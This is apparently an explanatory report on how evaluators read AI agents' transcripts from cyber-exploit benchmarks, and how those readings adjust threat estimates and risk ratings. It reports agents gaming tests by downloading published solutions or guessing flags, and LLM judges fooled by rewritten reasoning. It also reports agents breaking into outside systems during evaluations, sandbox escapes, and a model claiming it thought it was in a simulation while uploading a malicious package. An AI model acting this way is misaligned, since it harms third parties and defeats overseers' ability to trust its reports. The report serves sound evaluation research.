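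An agent's decision can also fail to follow from its stated reasoning. Wang (2026) studied this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using poker agents that had to estimate their chance of winning, restate a betting rule, announce a decision and then act. When the agents announced the decision on a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it in 0.7% of its actions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. When a program tried to pick the decision out of ordinary prose, it reported contradictions in 26.4% of Haiku's actions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Most of these reports were wrong because the agents had mentioned several possible moves before choosing one, and the program misread which they chose.

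The agents followed their own rules less reliably. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and restated its rule to raise above about 22%, but then called instead of raising because the hand seemed marginal. In a later run, it misapplied its rule in 13.9% of decisions, and in 6.8% when prompted to apply the rule mechanically. Readers of transcripts can therefore rely more on an agent's statement of what it will do next than on its explanation of why. For example, a debugging agent might say that a certain result would disprove its theory, get that result and keep the theory.

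### Why a good test is better evidence than a good explanation

An agent can write "the ninth book may be overwriting the counter" whether or not that idea guides its work. An agent without that explanation in mind is much less likely to put book 5200 in ninth place and check whether the counter shows 5200. Any other number would also have counted against the explanation.

A test that could refute a proposed cause can be much stronger evidence of systematic reasoning than a sentence proposing a plausible cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all runs are systematic. Also suppose that the sentence appears in 90% of the systematic runs and 60% of the others, while the test appears in 60% of the systematic runs and 3% of the others. Finding the sentence raises the probability that a run is systematic from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6), and finding the test instead raises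 it to 95% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95).

A good test doesn't prove that the agent is reasoning systematically, because the scaffold may have required the test or the agent may have copied a familiar debugging routine. The agent's response to an unexpected result is stronger evidence, particularly if it drops its theory and its next command follows from what it has just learned.

LLM judges can give too much weight to an agent's stated reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 runs on web tasks and left every action and result unchanged. This raised the rate at which leading judges wrongly accepted failed runs by up to 90%. Telling the judges to be careful and giving them more computing time reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The paper recommends checking an agent's claims against what observably happened.

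### When judges agree and when they don't

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two readers who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader says "yes". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

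In the table, the κ values for shortcuts are calculated from published counts, and the others are as published.

| Question | Comparison | Runs or answers | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the exploit use the intended flaw? | GPT-5.5 and experts | 58 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Did the exploit use the intended flaw? | Claude Opus 4.6 and experts | 58 | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Did the agent attempt a shortcut? | Three-judge panel and humans | 400 | 87.8% | 0.75 |
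| Did a shortcut help the agent? | Three-judge panel and humans | 400 | 82.3% | 0.62 |
| Did a shortcut help, with no internet access? | Three-judge panel and humans | 100 | 70.0% | 0.24 |
| Does the reasoning acknowledge a flattery-type hint? | Two automated methods | 2,034 | 56.5% | 0.06 |

The first two rows come from ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues sampled 59 runs that had captured the flag, and two team members independently labelled whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended flaw. They resolved their disagreements and dropped one run that left both unsure. GPT-5.5 matched all 58 remaining labels. Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times counting an exploit of an unrelated flaw as an exploit of the intended one. With only 58 runs, GPT-5.5's true error rate could still be about 5%.

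In the main experiment, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and people decided the other 19. Only the Claude judge scored Claude Mythos Preview's runs, which are not among the 313, and it rejected 69 of the flags the model captured. In the audit, this judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw. If it made this mistake at the same rate with Mythos Preview, about five of the model's 157 successes would belong to other flaws, too few to change its standing.

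The shortcut figures come from *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study of software repair in which three open models judged whether coding agents had looked up or remembered an existing solution instead of working one out. The agents ran on the same three models, so each model judged some of its own runs. Depending on the agent and the conditions, the judges disagreed in up to 17.1% of runs about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and in up to 25.1% about whether a shortcut had helped.

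The judges split more often when the log held less direct evidence of a shortcut. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in nine programming languages, agents with internet access and ordinary instructions often downloaded the published solution, which leaves a command in the log. In 10% to 15% of those runs, the judges split on whether a shortcut had helped. Without internet access, nearly all the successful shortcuts came from memory, and the judges split on 22% to 25% of runs. They then had to infer from the agent's reasoning whether it was recalling code or writing its own. Readers of exploit transcripts face a similar problem when they try to tell a remembered technique from a new one.

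The panel's agreement with the human annotators was also lowest without internet access. In 100 such runs, the annotators found 24 helpful shortcuts and the panel found 30, but they agreed on only 12. The sampling favoured tasks on which the labels differed between conditions, so agreement might be higher in a typical set. The two annotators also divided the tasks between them, so Ludwig and colleagues couldn't measure how often two people would agree.

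The last row of the table shows that judges can disagree even when they have the same evidence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automated methods on the same 10,276 switched answers. They labelled the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases. The method that gave 82.6% searched for keywords, then asked three LLMs about the cases without a match. The method that gave 69.7% asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. On hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, the keyword method counted 883 acknowledgements that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that the keyword method did not. Most of the disagreement was about whether mentioning the hint was enough to count as acknowledging it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for acknowledging hints by one of these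 two methods and seventh by the other.

Judging whether a run was systematic is closer to the question Claude was asked than to a keyword search. An expert can check whether an exploit passes through a given piece of code by running it. To call a run systematic, a reader has to decide how much retrying is acceptable, weigh hundreds of steps, and judge what the agent would have done if a test had given the opposite result. None of the figures in the table measures agreement on whether an exploit transcript shows hypothesis-driven work or random retry, and AgentLens's human check covered only the types of individual actions. ExploitGym's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that labels of this kind are reliable.

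### The same behaviour under different scaffolds

Evaluators might try to avoid such judgements by counting behaviours, such as hitting errors or testing edits. In May 2026, *Same Signal, Different Semantics* examined whether these counts mean the same thing for different agents. It covered 64,380 software-repair runs by 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 scaffolds. The researchers compared solved and unsolved runs within each configuration that had enough of both.

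| Behaviour | Configurations where less of it went with success | Configurations where more of it went with success |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, as a share of steps | 47 | 48 |
| Steps that follow soon after an error | 37 | 63 |
| Tests, as a share of actions | 29 | 55 |
| Moving back and forth between the same steps | 102 | 8 |
| Total number of steps | 111 | 4 |

The results for errors varied more between configurations than sampling noise can explain, so at least some of the disagreement is real. The almost even split of 47 to 48 would not show this alone, because it could arise by chance if errors had no connection with success in any configuration. The researchers suggest that errors indicate floundering in a scaffold built for long exploration, but persistent repair in one built around a tight cycle of editing and testing. A rule that labels error-filled runs as random retry could therefore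 work for one agent and mislabel another's runs.

The scaffold affects how an agent behaves. When the researchers compared Claude 4 Sonnet's behavior in eight scaffolds, the choice of scaffold accounted for 78% of the variation in a typical measure of its actions. Scaffold choice also explained 64% of the differences between configurations in how run length related to success, while model family explained 10%.

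It is less clear that scaffolds cause the meaning of errors to reverse. Scaffolds explained 35.5% of the differences for error rate, but randomly shuffled scaffold names explained about 33% on average across the behaviours studied. Differences in task difficulty could also have produced some of the reversals, and they complicate the apparently consistent result for run length. The agents could also see the tests, which may have changed how often they ran them.

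### Knowing how the run ended

A reader who knows that an exploit worked may see a plan in a series of guesses. Suppose an agent working on the library program makes 12 unrelated changes, each with a sentence explaining why it might help, and the twelfth works. The last explanation looks like insight, and a few of the earlier failures look like steps towards it. If the run had stopped after the eleventh change, the same explanations would have looked like excuses. Similarly, a sensible investigation may look aimless if it ran out of time before it succeeded.

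Much of the evidence about agents' reasoning comes from readers who knew the outcome. Seunghyun Lee read Mythos Preview's transcripts to check its successes, while the UK AI Security Institute's researchers chose failed runs for their first reading. ExploitGym's judges saw only runs that had captured the flag. Knowing the outcome did little harm to their task, because a captured flag doesn't show which flaw the agent used, but it could easily influence a judgement about whether the agent had a plan.

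The published summary of GPT-5.4's exploit carries the same risk. It labels the second step, the clearest sign of reasoning in the run, a "Hypothesis". Wang and colleagues shortened the transcript after they knew the run had succeeded. The summary doesn't show whether the agent used that word before the test or the researchers added it afterwards, so the test itself is firmer evidence than the label.

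Hiding the outcome from readers is difficult, because a successful exploit transcript usually ends with the flag.

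## How does evidence about process change a threat estimate?

A threat estimate is a judgement of how much harm a given kind of actor could do with a model, and how likely that is. It usually starts from a success count, and transcripts can show that the count is too high or too low. Some of these corrections come from spotting refusals or downloaded answers, which are much easier to recognise than hypotheses, so they don't depend on the disputed labels for reasoning.

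### From a success count to a threat

GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits in ExploitGym. To judge how dangerous the model is, an evaluator also has to ask who could get the same result, against which targets, at what cost and how reliably.

The number of exploits can depend entirely on who is using the model. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under programmes for approved researchers, in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters that ordinary users face. With OpenAI's default filters back on and the default prompt, GPT-5.5 was blocked before its first tool call on 88.2% of tasks, and on the rest it never got past initial exploration. An ordinary customer who asked in the same way would get no exploits. Someone who had a copy of the model or a way around the filters might get closer to 120.

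How much skill the attacker needs also matters. In an earlier study by RAND, a research organisation, people with August 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person did little more than deal with frozen processes, which means far more people could now solve these tasks.

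Targets differ in value and in how well people defend them. Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and weights successes by the money stolen. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next model. RAND's targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think useful tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that testing only offence leaves out the help defenders get from AI.

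Reliability can mean how often the agent manages to write an exploit or how often the finished exploit works, and the two are easy to confuse. An attacker may be able to hide failed attempts to write an exploit, but when a finished exploit fails, it does so on the victim's computer, where the failure may be harder to hide.

### Findings that raise or lower the estimate

| What the transcript shows | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
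|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Raises it for actors who can get past the refusal | The model didn't try, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability |
| Early surrender | Raises it | A different prompt or scaffold might keep the agent working |
| Near miss | Raises it, mainly for skilled actors | A person could supply the missing step |
| Leaked answer | Lowers it | A real target rarely comes with a published answer |
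| Unrealistic setting | Lowers it | Defences missing from the test might have stopped the attack |
| Use of a different flaw | Could do either | The agent may have discovered the flaw or remembered it |

The size of each correction is harder to judge than its direction. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts every refusal as a success to get an upper bound. On one set of 60 laboratory questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's 80% threshold. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks, so the same rule would raise its score from 54 solved tasks to 90. That is probably far too high as a best guess, because GPT-5.4 solved only about 6% of the tasks it didn't refuse. At that rate, it would have solved about two of the 36.

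Attackers can also retry after a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused requests designed to get around its cybersecurity safety training 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests models with repeated attacks, and a model passes only if it withholds dangerous help every time.

GPT-5.5 built primitives inside V8's sandbox on 13 ExploitBench flaws but didn't complete any of the exploits without its own scaffold. A browser expert might be able to finish the exploits, but a novice couldn't use the partial work. Counting only full exploits therefore underestimates how much the model helps expert attackers.

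### What agents found online

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used LLM reviewers to search its old evaluation logs for cheating. In late 2025, it reported that some agents with internet access had found published solutions to their tasks. On Cybench, its reviewers identified three such successes by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier model o3. They also found two software repairs in which o3 had looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

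Cheating had a small effect on scores. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three false successes would raise GPT-5's score by 7.5 percentage points if it had one attempt at each task, and by less if it had several. CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but no guess was right, so guessing did not inflate the scores.

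When an agent solves a task using a leaked answer, the success may still count, at least in part, toward the threat estimate. Copying the flag from someone's write-up wouldn't help an attacker, because the write-up doesn't contain a real victim's secrets. But real attackers do read about known flaws, so an agent that finds a published method and applies it is working as they might.

CAISI also found agents that had produced the required effect on a server without using the assigned flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took one server offline by flooding it with data. Flooding is a real attack, though a crude one, but it is no evidence that the model could exploit the flaw. CAISI decided to adopt a newer version of the benchmark that closes such loopholes.

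### From 226 flags to 45 exploits

ExploitGym gives three different counts for the same model, and each supports a different estimate.

| Count, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | 226 | 210 |
| Flags captured through the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| Those tasks solved again with standard mitigations on | 45 | 21 |

The two models are almost level on flags, but Mythos Preview has more than twice as many exploits once the mitigations are on.

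The judge excluded 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags because the agent had reached them by another route, usually by switching to a more useful flaw nearby. An agent that switches this way has both found and exploited a vulnerability, which is more than the task required, so the drop to 157 isn't simply a reduction in threat. GPT-5.5 had 90 excluded flags, so the exclusion leaves out even more of what it did.

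Other excluded runs may deserve less weight. Wang and colleagues note that agents may already know about flaws in older versions of a program, and their judge also rejects copies of public exploits. A remembered flaw threatens only systems that nobody has updated. That is still a threat, since Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. A good estimate would separate discovered flaws from remembered ones, which requires reading the transcripts.

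The right count also depends on the question. The intended-flaw count is more useful to a software company deciding how urgently to fix one flaw, because the company needs to know whether an agent can exploit that flaw. Someone estimating how often an attacker could get in by any route should start with the flag count.

The drop from 157 to 45 is closer to a real reduction, because the mitigations are standard defences. But 45 is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues reran only the 157 tasks, so the 69 excluded routes had no chance to succeed with the mitigations on. Chance variation could also explain about a quarter of the 112 exploits that disappeared, since Mythos Preview's two-hour totals with the mitigations off differed by 30 between experiments.

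The counts also differ between targets, which can't be seen from the totals. Each cell below gives the count with mitigations off, then the count with them on.

| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |

Mythos Preview is ahead on ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 is ahead on the kernel, where Wang and colleagues regard success as an especially important sign of advanced ability. An evaluator worried about browsers would therefore rank the two models differently from one worried about Linux servers.

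Mythos Preview's success rate depends on how many of the tasks are solvable. Epoch AI reports the benchmark team's estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit with mitigations off. If the true figure is 65%, about 584 of the 898 tasks are solvable, and the model's 157 successes are 27% of those, compared with 17% of all tasks.

### Does an attacker need insight?

An attacker needs only one working exploit. If an agent finds it on the hundredth attempt, the victim is no safer than if the agent had worked it out from the source code. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its models' ability to work alone for longer was opening the way to brute-force attacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

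Easy retries are most dangerous when the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, because the defender then sees only the finished exploit. The attacker also needs to search only once, since the same exploit may work on many computers running that version of the software.

Retries become expensive when they reach a real target. A failed exploit may crash the program and alert its defenders. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so stability is often critical for the exploits that people buy and sell. Suppose an attacker uses one exploit on a series of systems until the first failure alerts everyone. If each use works independently with probability p, the average number of successes before that failure is

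p / (1 − p)

On average, an exploit that works half the time succeeds once before its first failure. At 90% reliability it succeeds nine times, and at 99% it succeeds 99 times. Mythos Preview's almost perfectly reliable exploit for CVE-2023-6702 could therefore do much more damage than the less reliable public ones, even though each would count equally as a success.

Reasoning is also more likely than luck to carry over to new targets. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra offers some evidence of this. The company's experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual mitigations, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra presumably reused much of what it had learned.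 But it could run up to 64 sub-agents, which left plenty of room for trial and error, and the times don't show how much it relied on that rather than on reasoning.

There is less evidence on whether retries would alert defenders, because benchmarks rarely include defenders. Irregular tested Astra on short challenges, and its average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion. Avoiding detection may therefore be harder for Astra than breaking in.

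The case for ignoring process is strong when an attacker can practise in private and already has a working exploit. It is much weaker for an attack on a live network, where each guess may leave a trace. It is also weaker for forecasts, because what a model will do with next year's flaws depends on whether its methods will still work on them.

### Was Mythos Preview overrated?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. Critics thought the company was exaggerating. GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many benchmarks, and its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and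 reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI reviewed the dispute in June 2026 and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. Their 90% confidence intervals (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap, but ExploitBench and the ExploitGym results with mitigations on both show a clear gap between the models. Epoch AI also found that some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

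The debate about how well models find flaws is partly about how much they rely on brute force. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using Mythos Preview to secure their software, so the increase could have come from a model that understood code better or from many more searches. Epoch AI concludes that it's unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. AISLE's result doesn't resolve this either, since recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in an entire program.

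Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a hypothesis about a flaw by writing an exploit. This makes a large search more useful because people have fewer worthless results to check. The curl case doesn't fit this account well, since only one of the five reports described a real flaw, although the maintainers said there weren't many false alarms.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that such abilities are harmless, because ordinary users had the version with filters. Those filters stopped every attempt in Wang and colleagues' test, so the lack of a catastrophe is better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than about what someone could do without them.

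Anthropic had reasons for restricting Mythos Preview beyond the number of flaws it found. According to Cheng and colleagues, the greatest concern in internal testing was that the model could turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine those into complete attacks. The evidence available in June 2026 supports that concern. The model's ability to develop exploits doesn't seem to have been overrated, although its ability to find flaws may have been.

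### How risk decisions use transcripts

OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first model it had rated that high. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. A success count can't establish that nobody helped or that a strategy was new, so applying the definition requires evidence about process.

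OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on its experts' tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. After the rating, OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

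OpenAI used transcripts in this assessment mainly to check scores. It says Astra's perfect ExploitBench result may be inflated, and gives the example of Astra using a V8 flaw it remembered. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI had another agent audit the logs because it decided the public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered. Transcripts also contributed to its decision to retire a biology test, because early versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test environment that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI's published reasons for the Critical rating don't distinguish methodical runs from lucky ones, although they mention that Astra needs far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol.

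Anthropic's assessments distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them. Claude Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation, and in July 2026 Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 was allowed to do some work on vulnerabilities in source code. The company also bases access on who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new version is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment.

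Official evaluators have mostly used transcripts to catch errors in their measurements. The UK AI Security Institute reads transcripts to check whether its pass rates are misleading, for example because of bugs in a test, and CAISI's transcript review led it to change its benchmarks. In both cases, the transcripts affect a threat estimate by making the success count more accurate.

Transcripts matter more when the possible attacker is the model itself. OpenAI now plans for this as well as for misuse by people, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while running ExploitGym. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal its answers. OpenAI then built tests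 from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using simple signs of internet access to narrow them down to 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

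The most serious incident shows why evaluators can't rely on a model's own account. While working to upload a malicious package to a public software library, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and judged its actions consistent with knowing this. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain.
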